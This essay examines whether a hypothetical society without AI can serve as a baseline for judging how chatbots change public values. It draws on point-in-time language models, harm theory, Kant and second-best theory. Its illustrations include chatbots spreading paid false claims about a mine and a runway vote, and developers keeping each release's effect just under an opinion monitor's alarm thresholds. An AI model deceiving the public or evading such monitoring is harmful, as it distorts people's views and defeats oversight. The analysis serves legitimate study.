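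They also asked the models about 1,744 events. By the more lenient of two standards, Talkie gave correct information about 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of later ones. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. TypewriterLM's low figure for later events is less reassuring, because a model that recalls only a fifth of earlier events would probably also fail to recall much of what leaked. These tests also measure knowledge of facts rather than values. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked in, and that this would be hard to detect.

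Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930 with *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on 187 texts from the period. In one, the model has to write what an Indian nationalist historian might have said in 1922 about the origins of Western education in India. On writing tasks like this, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on a scale where genuine answers average 90, while Talkie scored 32.9. But Talkie did best on a separate test of whether models assign a higher probability to genuine period answers than to wrong or anachronistic ones.

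Language models have quickly become better at imitating the prose of earlier periods. In 2025, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that a model given examples of period prose still didn't write in period style. Current models get the style roughly right but exaggerate it, with overly pious women and too many thees and thous. A simulated society without AI could be exaggerated in the same way, with too many people who love handwriting and distrust machines.

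None of this measures opinion, though Yakura and colleagues did compare Talkie's verdicts on matters such as married women taking paid jobs with Gallup polls. The two agreed in direction on five of eight questions, and coin flips would match at least that many 36 percent of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later because no earlier ones exist on these topics.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of models with a training cutoff in each month from 2013 to 2024. This series is more useful for simulating a world that branches off from ours when ChatGPT appeared. The October 2022 model should contain nothing about ChatGPT, though it learned from a web that recommender systems had already influenced.

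### Missing voices and added preferences

Published writing comes disproportionately from elites. Underwood and colleagues note that a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very difficult to build. Varnum suggested to Scientific American that researchers could weight the models' answers to correct for this bias, or check them against other historical records. But weighting helps only with groups that left some writing. If farm labourers wrote almost nothing, giving their simulated answers more weight just gives more weight to what educated people imagined about them.

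Developers also add preferences after the main training, by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate Talkie's answers, and acknowledge that such feedback makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, an earlier version of Talkie tended to answer in lists. When Yakura and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-5.5, it avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 attempts. This reluctance probably comes more from its developers than from the public.

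This later stage can also distort how groups differ. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that models without it shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while models with it roughly doubled them. A real 20-point gap between two parties would come out as about 14 points without the later training and about 40 with it. Models without the later training seem better for a baseline, although they are harder to instruct.

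### Filling in, recreating and projecting

Researchers use simulated respondents for three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. For example, the question might be whether it is acceptable to send a condolence letter somebody else wrote. Filling in means estimating the answers of people who took part in a 2022 survey but skipped that question. Recreating means estimating what the public would have said in October 2022, when perhaps no survey asked it. Projecting means estimating what the public would say in December 2026 if chatbots had never appeared, and it is the only one of the three that gives today's V(no AI).

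Park and colleagues' accuracy figures measure filling in, and Talkie and TypewriterLM are attempts at recreating. Success at either is weak evidence of success at projecting, which also requires a sequence of events between the two dates. A model whose training data ends in October 2022 simulates people who know nothing about the four years since, so someone has to supply the events of those years.

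The actual news won't do, because AI has influenced it, much as the flour cartel influenced grain prices. If researchers invent the news instead, they have to decide how jobs, elections and other technologies would have developed without AI. In symbols,

P(v | no AI) = Σ_h P(v | h) · P(h | no AI)

where v is a value profile and h is one possible history since the branch point. A language model may help with the first factor on the right, which describes how people respond to given events. The second already assumes an answer about the world without AI.

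Suppose 47 percent of adults now put security above self-expression. A model predicts 50 percent after four years of poor job prospects and 42 percent after four good years. The estimated effect of AI then depends on how likely poor prospects would have been without it. An 80 percent chance gives an expected baseline of 48.4 percent, which implies that AI made people slightly less concerned with security. A 20 percent chance gives 43.6 percent, which implies that AI made them more concerned.

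The model could also write the news, one month at a time. Simulated people would react to each month's news, and their reactions would influence the next month's news. But if they overreact as much as they did in the experiments, each month's exaggeration could carry over into the next.

A 2024 study by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans is perhaps the closest anyone has come to testing a projection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) recounts that a version of GPT-3 trained on text from before Covid predicted the attitudes and arguments of Republicans and Democrats on vaccine mandates. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which question to ask, whereas someone projecting opinion from 2019 would first have had to foresee a pandemic and a dispute over mandates. Party politics may also be easy to predict. *Large Language Models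 as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes elections as a uniquely favourable case because so much online text discusses who votes for whom.

### Easier to describe, harder to predict

Guilbeault and colleagues argued in October 2026 that AI makes culture easier to describe but harder to predict, and playfully compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. When pollsters identify a new group of voters, campaigns write messages for it, and the messages change what the group thinks. AI extends this feedback to much of culture, because the models that researchers use to measure culture also write, recommend and persuade. Guilbeault and colleagues supported the argument with examples, such as models that deteriorate when trained on other models' output, but they didn't measure a fall in forecast accuracy.

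If they are right, opinion in a society without AI should be easier to project than opinion in ours, because no AI would be influencing it. But researchers would find it harder to learn how to project it, since all their data after 2022 comes from a society with AI. They also couldn't use today's surveys to score the projection, because a correct one should differ from the survey results wherever AI has affected opinion.

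### Can AI set the standard for judging AI?

Suppose developers train their models to favour tolerance and caution, and four years of talking to these models make the public more tolerant and cautious. Someone then uses one of the models to estimate what the public would have valued without AI. If the model's preferences influence the estimate, it may show the public becoming more tolerant and cautious anyway. Comparing the estimate with the public's actual values would then show no effect from AI, because the same training shifted both.

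One reply is to use many models from rival developers and score them on periods before AI. A model trained only on text from before 2015 can project attitudes for 2018, and surveys from that year then show how far off it was. No chatbot influenced those surveys, so they would provide a check on the models' estimates that doesn't depend on AI.

The two parts of this reply differ in strength. Suppose each model's error combines a part that all the models share, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an independent part of its own, with a standard deviation of 4. The error in the average of K models then has a standard deviation of

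√(3² + 4²/K)

The total error is 5 points for one model and 3.3 for ten, and it never falls below 3. Comparing the models with one another reveals only the independent part of the error. The shared part may well be large because, as Levine and colleagues point out, modern models all learned from the web, directly or through one another's output. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite evidence that models converge on similar values as they get bigger. Old surveys can reveal both kinds of error, so testing models against them answers the objection better than adding more models does.

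A bound that holds for one topic may fail for another. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that when models answer World Values Survey questions, their bias varies by topic. There is also little history to score projections against. In Malamud and colleagues' series, a four-year projection could start in any of about 70 months and still end before ChatGPT's release, but only two such projections fit in that period without overlapping.

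### The strongest feasible test

A strong test would have several organisations train models on text from before 2014, and again on text from before 2018, without using AI to rate the models' answers. The safeguards for a filed baseline would apply too, and the questions would preferably come from surveys whose results never appeared online. The test would compare the models' projections with simple rules such as "no change", which human forecasters have often failed to beat.

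Each model should make every projection twice, once with the actual news from the projected years and once with news the model invents. The first projection shows how well the model predicts people's responses to known events. The second is closer to what a baseline requires, and its errors will probably be much larger.

These trials would also show how big an "AI effect" the method finds when there were no chatbots to cause one. If the gap between projected and actual opinion had a standard deviation of 5 points before 2022, a 6-point gap in 2026 would be weak evidence of an AI effect, and the gap would have to reach about 10 points to stand out.

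Even a model that passed these trials might be bad at predicting opinion without a given technology, because the trials only test whether it can project history as it happened. Researchers could run a small test of this using places that lost a product. India banned TikTok in 2020, so researchers could have a model trained only on earlier data project Indian opinion under the ban, then compare the projection with later surveys. But Indians could soon watch similar short videos on Instagram and YouTube, so the ban changed far less than the absence of AI would.

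No survey can show which projection of a society without AI is right, and models with equally good records may produce different projections. Ten such models might estimate acceptance of the condolence letter at anywhere from 25 to 38 percent. If 45 percent accept it in the actual world, as in the earlier invented example, all ten estimates imply that AI raised acceptance, at least under the history the models were given.

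## Why would the values of a society without AI have authority?

If the models agreed and were right, a developer would know how many people would accept the condolence letter in a society without AI. But if 30 percent would accept it there and 45 percent accept it now, the developer would still need a reason to give the 30 percent figure any weight. People in that society would have ordinary prejudices, and they would know less than we do about what AI is good for.

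### The independence argument

The best case for listening to people in a society without AI is that the AI systems being judged did not produce their values. This doesn't require them to be wiser or freer than we are. An engineer can't measure how much a steel bar expands in an oven with a steel ruler in the same oven. A one-metre bar grows by about 0.6 millimetres when it warms by 50 degrees, but the ruler grows in proportion, so the bar still appears to measure one metre. Public approval of chatbots is similarly unreliable as a measure if chatbots have changed the standards by which people approve.

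*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when an AI system can change what consumers want, their engagement and purchases are not independent evidence that they are better off.

A made-up example shows why independence matters. A developer thinks its chatbot is equally likely to give good or bad advice about money and family, and asks a public whether it approves of the advice. If this public would approve of good advice with probability g and bad advice with probability b, then once it approves, the developer should believe the advice is good with probability g / (g + b).

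| Judge | Approves good advice | Approves bad advice | Confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed public, standards unaffected | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Same public, standards changed by the chatbot | 80% | 75% | 52% |
| Less informed public without AI | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The public without AI is a poorer judge than the informed public, but its approval gives the developer much more information than approval from people whose standards the chatbot has changed. Independence is only useful in a judge with some competence, since a coin flip is completely independent of AI but gives the developer no information.

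The values of a society without AI could show how far AI has moved ours and still be the wrong values to go back to. Similarly, if a ruler from a cool room has its zero mark in the wrong place, it gives the wrong length but still measures the expansion correctly, because the error is the same before and after.

### Independent of what?

People in a world without chatbots would still see advertising and propaganda, and ranking software would still choose many of the posts they read. The companies that make chatbots could therefore still have influenced their values. Google and Meta ranked what people saw online for years before they released chatbots. A baseline that branches off in 2022 includes that influence, which matters a lot if the question is whether companies should be free to collect personal data, and probably less if the question is about condolence letters.

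Older institutions shape values too. According to *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), distrust of strangers and the state can be an accurate response to bad institutions, and this distrust can outlast the institutions that caused it. An AI system that only follows people's existing preferences then helps keep a bad arrangement in place. Even without AI, a public's values may therefore result from someone else's power, and the independence argument gives no reason to prefer that power to a chatbot's.

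### Expected baselines and moral ones

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to distinguish threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept, so both need a baseline for comparison. In 1969 Robert Nozick proposed using the normal and expected course of events as that baseline. A robber who demands your wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because you would otherwise expect to keep both your wallet and your life.

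But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. In one of Nozick's cases, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what will probably happen, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the slave would prefer. Alan Wertheimer argued in 1987 that the baseline must be moral, set by how people are entitled to be treated, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that he allows for several baselines, depending on what is at issue.

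Probable events can also mislead in the other direction. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The increase leaves customers worse off than before, but it is only a poorer offer, not a threat.

A society without AI is a baseline of the probable kind. Imagine a country where state television lies about a minority and, without AI, only 30 percent of people would support equal rights for that minority. Chatbots give accurate answers, and support reaches 50 percent. Judged against the society without AI, the chatbots distorted opinion by 20 points, but they may have brought it closer to what people would think if nobody had lied to them. That second baseline, the moral one, seems better here, but using it requires deciding which influences are wrongful, as in the sugar tax case, and lies on television count as much as lies from a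 chatbot.

Lawyers have added that the absence of intervention is rarely neutral. In 1923 the economist and lawyer Robert Hale attacked the idea that markets are free of coercion as long as the government stays out. A worker accepts low wages partly because the law stops people from taking food without paying for it. The state enforces the owner's right to that food, so a market with no wage laws still depends on state force.

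Cass Sunstein made a related argument in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), about a 1905 Supreme Court case. New York had banned bakeries from working their employees more than 10 hours a day or 60 a week, and the Court struck the limit down by five votes to four as a violation of liberty of contract (Reason, *Lochner and Liberty*). The legal historian Bernstein summarises Sunstein's view in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003): the justices treated the market under judge-made common law as part of nature, when it was a legal construct, so redistributive laws looked like interference with a natural order. Bernstein questioned this account. In *Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein replied that his article was admittedly not legal history, but maintained that the Court had used common-law baselines to question legislation.

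A society without AI is no more natural than a market without wage laws. Legislators decided what its advertisers could claim, officials decided what its schools taught, and owners decided what its newspapers printed. A developer who treats that society's values as neutral demands a justification for every change AI caused, but not for the values that were already there. The developer can still use this baseline, but has to defend choosing it over other baselines.

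### When something else would have had the same effect

The comparison with a society without AI has the same form as the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. That account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives an example in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off if the Joker hadn't done this, so the account implies that spraying the one eye didn't harm him.

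The same thing can happen with opinion. Support for a new mine is at 40 percent. The mining company pays a developer to make a chatbot spread false claims, and support rises to 50 percent. Without chatbots, the company would have made the same claims in a television campaign, and support would also have reached 50 percent. The effect of AI is then 50 − 50 = 0.

Zero is the right answer for predicting opinion, because the mine would have had the same support either way, but it is a poor answer for deciding whom to blame. It also weakens the baseline's authority, since a developer who follows the 50 percent is following opinion that the lie shaped in both worlds. Philosophers have several ways to get a different answer.

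| Repair | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Support now with support before the chatbot | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Joint causes | Remove both the chatbot and the plan for a campaign | 10 for the two together |
| Fixed substitute | Remove the chatbot but keep the campaign off the air | 50 − 40 = 10 |

A before-and-after comparison fails when things were already changing. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who drugs her child to stop him recovering from an illness. He is no worse off than before, but she has harmed him. Similarly, if a chatbot stopped support for a reform from rising, the comparison would show no effect.

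The second repair suits cases where several causes are each sufficient, such as two people who simultaneously fire fatal shots at the same victim. Neither shot alone made a difference, but together they harmed the victim. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that the best-known versions of this idea lead to contradictions. In one case, a man takes two painkillers. Either would cure his headache, but together they also give him mild heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harmed him, and these versions imply that the two together harmed him as well. But he would have been worse off taking neither, so the two together also benefited him. Even without this problem, the repair would give no separate figure for the chatbot.

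The third repair holds fixed what the substitute actually did. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, which Eve would otherwise have stolen. The relevant comparison is with a world where neither steals them. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) also allow some facts to be held at their actual values, then ask whether the event made the outcome worse than a default level. People can disagree about the default. If an AI system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies, the family may compare this with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital may compare it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. Beckers and colleagues regard this openness as an advantage, but it leaves the choice of baseline in dispute.

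The repaired comparison also no longer describes the society without AI, because that society would have seen the television campaign. Finding out what the chatbot did therefore requires a different imaginary world from finding out what people would otherwise have thought.

Some philosophers doubt that harm can be defined by any comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Johansson and Risberg propose that harming someone is just adversely affecting their well-being, and concede that this may be less illuminating than rival accounts. Adam Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been (*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, LSE, 2026).

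### When AI changes opinion for the better

Pre-emption can hide AI's influence completely. The opposite difficulty arises when the comparison correctly detects a change that is an improvement. Suppose a charity uses AI to compare thousands of letters refusing people disability benefits, and finds that the benefits office has been rejecting claims on unlawful grounds. Reporters check the files and confirm it. Support for reforming the office rises from 35 to 60 percent. Without AI, it would have reached only 38 percent.

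A rule that restored the values of the society without AI would remove 22 points of this support, even though the refusals would be just as unlawful. A chatbot trained to follow the rule would have to talk people out of a well-founded concern, much as the agent in the grid world put the vase back on the belt so that it would break.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar danger in a therapy chatbot that serves a user's initial preferences. If the user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. A baseline without AI would avoid this if Charlie would have questioned the patterns unaided, but it would also preserve them if he needed the chatbot's help to question them.

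A defender of the baseline can ask who decided that the new opinion was better. If today's public decided, AI may have influenced their judgment. The challenge is fair, but the reporters can answer it by reading the files themselves, without consulting a chatbot or imagining a society without AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that avoiding undesirable shifts in people's preferences requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate value change. Distance from a baseline can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from his exercise.

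### How people came to hold a belief

Some theories of coercion don't measure a victim's losses from a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that look at how the victim's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. Judgments of value change can similarly focus on what shifted opinion rather than how far it shifted.

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) sets out the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. In earlier work, Williams framed this as a question of whether a group would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

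Williams imagines people who believe that their society is just because their instructors taught them so. They realise that the instructors' authority comes from that society, so it is sound only if the society is just. They also see that the instructors belong to the group that benefits, which would explain why the instructors teach this even if it were false. They then have no reason to accept the teaching. Mathematics teachers also have power over their pupils, but they show pupils how to check the results, so pupils who understand how they learned mathematics needn't stop believing it.

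Aytac (2022, *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*) reads the principle as a ban on circular justification. That ban is very close to the independence argument, but Williams applies it to a belief's actual history, so nobody has to work out how a second society would have developed.

The test also applies to chatbots, although they rarely coerce anyone. Supporters of the mine who learn that the company paid for false claims lose their reason for supporting it, and it doesn't matter that television would have misled them just as well. Supporters of benefits reform can keep their view after learning that AI found the pattern, because they can still check the files. The test concerns only beliefs a person actually has, so the woman born in 2030 can use it even though she wouldn't exist in a world without AI.

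The test still requires some counterfactuals, including what people would think if they understood where a belief came from. Researchers could estimate this by telling a random half of the mine's supporters about the payment and the false claims. If 30 percent of that half changed their minds, compared with 10 percent of the rest, the disclosure would account for about 20 of the 30 percentage points. But people sometimes keep believing a claim after learning that it is false, so those who didn't change their minds may not have understood properly.

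It is also unclear which standards people should use when they reflect. If they keep all their current beliefs, they can approve almost anything. For example, someone who has learned to trust chatbots may consider "a chatbot told me" an excellent reason. If we replace their beliefs with our own, we no longer learn much about what they would accept. Williams suggests starting from their current beliefs and letting criticism change them step by step, which is more reasonable but can still lead to different results.

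Williams also concedes that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief. A man may have heard the same argument against the death penalty from a chatbot, his sister and a film. To find out whether the chatbot produced his view, we may have to ask whether he would have held it without the chatbot. That is another but-for question, though it concerns one man and a few conversations rather than a society's whole history.

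Aytac adds that a belief can fail the test without anyone having dominated the person who holds it. Some people accept a state's authority because the way it treats outsiders strengthens an identity they share with its rulers. Similarly, people might defend an AI company because using its products makes them feel part of a group. They may have no good reason for their view, but that doesn't show the company manipulated them.

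The test is least helpful when a change in values involves no claim that anyone can check. In the experiment on advice to strangers, chatbots that avoided advocating any values still led people to give more weight to achievement and power. Those people could learn that the chatbots had influenced them and still not know whether to change back.

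## Can a world nobody can know still guide judgement?

Williams's test gives little guidance on changes that involve no checkable claim, such as a shift towards achievement and power. A developer might still use the society without AI as a guide in such cases, even after accepting that nobody can describe it. Philosophers call such a standard a regulative ideal, which directs thought or action although people can never reach it or fully know it.

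### What Kant asked of an ideal

Immanuel Kant explained how such ideals work in the Appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). His main example is the complete unity of knowledge, in which everything we know forms a single system. Nobody will ever have such a system, and nothing in experience corresponds to it, so using the idea constitutively, as though it described an object, is a mistake. Used regulatively, the idea gives inquiry a direction, which Kant thinks inquiry can't do without. He compares it to a mirror, in which things seem to stand behind the glass. They don't, but the illusion lets us see what is behind our backs.

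The idea leads people to look for connections. Someone who studies the mind and finds both memory and imagination should ask whether they are one power. Kant also describes how astronomers first took the planets' orbits to be circles, then noticed deviations and looked for a rule that covered them. That search led them to ellipses and eventually to gravity.

In *Regulative Ideals*, a chapter of *The Role of the Unrealisable* (1994), Dorothy Emmet examines how people use unrealisable ideals in practical reasoning. She warns that idealists who expect to realise an ideal easily become cynical when they fail, and she thinks the cynicism is just as mistaken as the expectation. A developer could make both mistakes with V(no AI) by treating a forecast of it as a measurement and then, once the forecast proves unreliable, deciding that AI's influence on values doesn't matter.

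Kant's account suggests that an ideal can guide people only if it has enough content for them to judge what comes closer to it. Kant says that what is "greatest and absolutely complete can be determinately thought", even though we never encounter it. Pure water doesn't occur in nature, for example, but a chemist knows what it would be and can tell that a sample with 1 percent impurities is closer to it than one with 5 percent.

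People also need some assurance that getting closer is an improvement. Kant argues that following the ideas of reason can extend our knowledge but never work against it. The astronomers gained something at each step, whether or not anyone ever completes the system.

### Telling nearer from farther

Kant's ideals are out of reach, but we can work out what they contain by imagining the greatest or most complete case. We can't work out the values of a society without AI this way, because it is an ordinary society and not a perfect one. Some of its values may also be indeterminate.

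The invented figures for trust in technology companies show how this affects "nearer". In those figures, 40 percent of people in the actual world trust these companies with their data. Suppose a public debate lowers that to 36 percent.

| World without AI | Expected trust | Distance from 40% | Distance from 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 32% | 8 | 4 |
| Technical failure | 38% | 2 | 2 |
| Chip shortage | 46% | 6 | 10 |

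The same change in values moves the public closer to one society without AI and farther from another, while its distance from the third stays the same.

Robust verdicts help with some opinions. In the same example, 45 percent accept a condolence letter that somebody else wrote, and the expected figures in the three worlds without AI are 28, 30 and 33 percent. A fall to 40 percent would bring opinion closer to all three figures. Below about 33 percent, the verdict is no longer robust, because a further fall would take opinion away from the figure for the world with the chip shortage.

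It is harder still to say whether public values as a whole have moved nearer to those of the society without AI. If acceptance of the letter falls by 5 points and trust falls by 4, somebody has to decide how much each opinion counts, and the society without AI doesn't supply those weights. It also gives no direction on questions its members never faced, such as whether a chatbot should say "I love you". Robust verdicts can therefore guide judgement on particular opinions, but not on a society's values taken together.

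Kant describes what happens when people forget they lack this knowledge. In his day, some scholars insisted that nations and families had fixed hereditary characters, while others attributed every difference to circumstances. He thought the matter lay too deep for either side to have any insight into it, and that each was really expressing a preference for finding variety or unity. If a company says trust would have reached 39 percent without AI and a campaign group says 31 percent, they may be having the same kind of argument.

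### When a step nearer makes things worse

Even if we knew the values of the society without AI, and knew they were better than ours, moving part of the way towards them could still make things worse.

Economists found this problem in their own ideal of perfect competition. They had shown that perfectly competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains how Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one part of the economy can't meet the ideal conditions, meeting them everywhere else isn't necessarily the best policy. Real markets fall short of perfect competition, so making each of them as competitive as possible may not be best.

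Lancaster's illustration, which Gradoz (2025) reprints in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, has three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. Ideally, each would charge what it costs to produce one more unit. Since the first monopoly charges more than that, the regulator should generally let the regulated one charge more too. Gradoz also gives the example of someone who forgot to buy chocolate for a chocolate cake, and who would do better to switch recipes than to carry on with the remaining ingredients.

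Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, put the idea in symbols. Suppose the value y depends on two things:

y = f(x, z)

The best result comes at x = x\* and z = z\*. If z cannot reach z\*, the best x may not be x\*, and the best available z may not be the one closest to z\*.

Now suppose a country is holding a referendum on a new runway, and each side has a chatbot that spreads false claims. The supporters' chatbot adds a points to the Yes share and the opponents' chatbot takes b points away:

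Yes share = 51 + a − b

Without AI, a and b are both 0 and Yes gets 51 percent. In the actual world, a is 12 and b is 10. The government can shut down the supporters' chatbot but not the other one, which a foreign company runs.

| Chatbots in use | Yes share | Distance from the result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 53% | 2 |
| Opponents' only | 41% | 10 |
| Supporters' only | 63% | 12 |
| Neither | 51% | 0 |

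Shutting down the supporters' chatbot removes more than half of AI's influence but leaves opinion five times as far from where it would have been without AI. Yes now loses, though it would have won in a world without AI. While b stays at 10, support returns to 51 percent only if the supporters' chatbot keeps 10 of its 12 points. The theorem is about quantities that trade off against one another, so the runway example only illustrates its lesson.

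Hammerton and Patra think philosophers have read too much into that lesson. The theorem shows only that the nearest available option may not be the best one. If a doctor prescribes a rub for your ankle and drops for your dry eyes, and the pharmacy has only the drops, you should still use them. But if one pill treats your heart and another controls the first pill's dangerous side effects, taking only one may be a bad idea. The answer depends on whether the parts work separately. The two chatbots resemble the pills, because each partly cancels the other's effect on the vote.

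Schwarz suggests in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that getting as close as possible to the ideal is still good advice if we measure closeness in things that are valuable in themselves, contribute separately, and are always better to have more of. Distance from a society without AI is not like that, but freedom from deception may be. If the two chatbots deceived different voters, 22 percent of the electorate voted because of a false claim when both were running, and only 10 percent did after the government shut one down. Judged by the number of people deceived, the shutdown was an improvement. It may still have been unfair to the supporters, which is a reason to act against both chatbots, but not a reason to let the supporters' chatbot go on deceiving 10 percent of voters so that the total comes out right.

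The philosopher Gerald Gaus found a similar difficulty in plans for a perfectly just society. In a 2018 reply to critics, Gaus imagines a society that must organise public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy runs public goods and the market handles the rest. Someone gives this arrangement 50 points for justice, and 100 to an ideal in which people vote on everything except private goods.

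Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society nearer to that ideal but lower justice to 40, because the rich may control the vote while the market still sets incomes. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would take the society farther from the ideal but raise justice to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma The Choice. It arises because the institutions affect one another. If each contributed separately, justice would change smoothly from one arrangement to the next. The more they interact, the more the path to the ideal resembles a route through mountains to the highest peak, which goes down as well as up.

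Some followers of John Rawls, whose theory of justice is a leading example of this kind of thinking, reply that citizens work out what full justice means while they deal with existing injustices, so they may never face The Choice. That reply doesn't help us judge by a society without AI, because people can understand injustice better without learning what that society would have valued. Gaus's walker also goes downhill to reach a summit worth 100 points, but nobody has shown that the society without AI would score higher than ours. A school that bans AI while employers still demand it may leave its pupils worse off, perhaps with no later gain to make up for it.

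### Does anyone need the perfect case?

Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can do without such ideals. He wrote that identifying a perfectly just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a theory to guide our choice of policies. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) calls this the Redundancy Claim. We can see that famine in a rich world is unjust without first describing perfect justice, so the ideal isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because we can know which option is best without knowing how to rank the others. For example, someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

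In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, Valentini defends Rawls by arguing that abolishing slavery makes a society more just, but we can't say what that society still lacks without an account of full justice. Valentini adds that Rawls's ideal is a set of principles rather than a blueprint to copy. Fair equality of opportunity, for example, may require affirmative action in a society with racial prejudice and rule it out in a society without any. The same principle can therefore require different policies in different conditions, including bad ones.

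The philosopher David Estlund accepts part of Sen's point but still defends ideals. According to Hammerton and Patra, he rejects in *Utopophobia* the assumption that meeting more of an ideal's conditions always makes things better. But a standard can be correct even if it is a poor guide to the next step. In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006), Estlund treats ideal deliberation as a way of reaching correct answers. He uses it to notice where a real debate has gone wrong, whereas other theorists want real debates to mirror it as far as possible. He allows that the remedy may be another departure from the ideal, such as a disruptive protest against a side that dominates the discussion.

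These replies work for justice because the ideal includes an account of what makes a society good. The society without AI provides no such account, so we can't use it to identify what our values still lack. Sen's objection therefore applies to it with more force. We don't need to know how people would have voted without AI to condemn a chatbot that lies about a runway, and we couldn't use that knowledge to decide whether a new opinion is better or worse.

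The objection doesn't apply to attribution, though. To say how much of a change AI caused, we need to compare the actual world with one without AI, even if our estimate of that world is rough. The society without AI then has a more limited role than a Kantian ideal, and there are at least four ways to use it in such a role.

### Four modest uses

Before a developer trains a system on new preference data, reviewers could be required to say whether the change in values would have happened without AI, and to give their evidence. Kant would call the idea behind this question heuristic, because it guides people's search without describing what they will find. *Unified and pluralistic ideals for data sharing and reuse in biodiversity* describes scientists using regulative ideals in much the same way, by comparing their current practice with the ideal, noting the differences and revising the practice.

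The question uses the world without AI only as a contrast, and reviewers may answer "we can't tell." Asking about a whole society without AI reminds them of influences that reach everyone, such as changes in jobs and schools, which a comparison of users with non-users would miss. If they asked only where a change came from, they might look only at what users heard from chatbots, though that simpler question would be enough for judging a paid campaign of false claims. The most likely abuse is that a company would paste "this trend began before 2022" into every review, or ask the question only about changes it dislikes.

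A rule about who bears the burden of proof matters more because so little can be proved. Suppose surveys show ten shifts in opinion since a developer trained its last model, and the evidence settles whether AI was the cause for only two of them. How the developer treats the other eight then depends on the rule. If the developer has to prove that a shift would have happened without AI, it must disregard all eight, perhaps including the support for reforming the benefits office. If critics have to prove that AI caused the shift, the developer can follow all eight.

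This rule depends heavily on the world without AI, because one side has to prove something about it. The rule is also easy to abuse. Anyone who opposes a popular change can demand proof that nobody could supply, and a company that holds the relevant data can insist that outsiders prove their case without it. In *Bigelow*, the wrongdoers bore the risk of uncertainty only after somebody had shown that they broke the law. A fairer rule would make the developer show what persuaded people and whether it was true. The developer can investigate this, and the rule would not need to refer to a society without AI.

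Warnings require even less knowledge of a world without AI, only a record of how fast opinions moved before chatbots. A monitor could flag any opinion that changes unusually fast, and somebody would then look into the cause. Suppose yearly changes on a typical question had a standard deviation of 2 points, and the monitor flagged any change of more than 4 points. With 200 questions, about nine would trigger a warning each year by chance.

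The monitor would also miss slow changes. If AI moves an opinion by 1 point a year on top of the ordinary variation, the chance of a warning in any one year is only about 7 percent, compared with 5 percent if AI has no effect. A second alarm for changes over ten years, with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, would catch the shift about a third of the time. Developers who know the limits could keep the effect of each release just below them, and politicians could treat a flagged opinion as discredited. Opinion can also move fast because people have learned something, so a warning should only be a reason to investigate.

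Finally, developers could agree not to train or instruct a system to move the public's views on contested questions in any direction, including back towards an estimate of what people would have thought without AI. The idea of a society without AI suggests this restraint, since no AI company shaped its members' views, but the restraint would work just as well without the comparison. Reviewers can check it by reading a system's instructions, training goals and product test results, without having to forecast anything.

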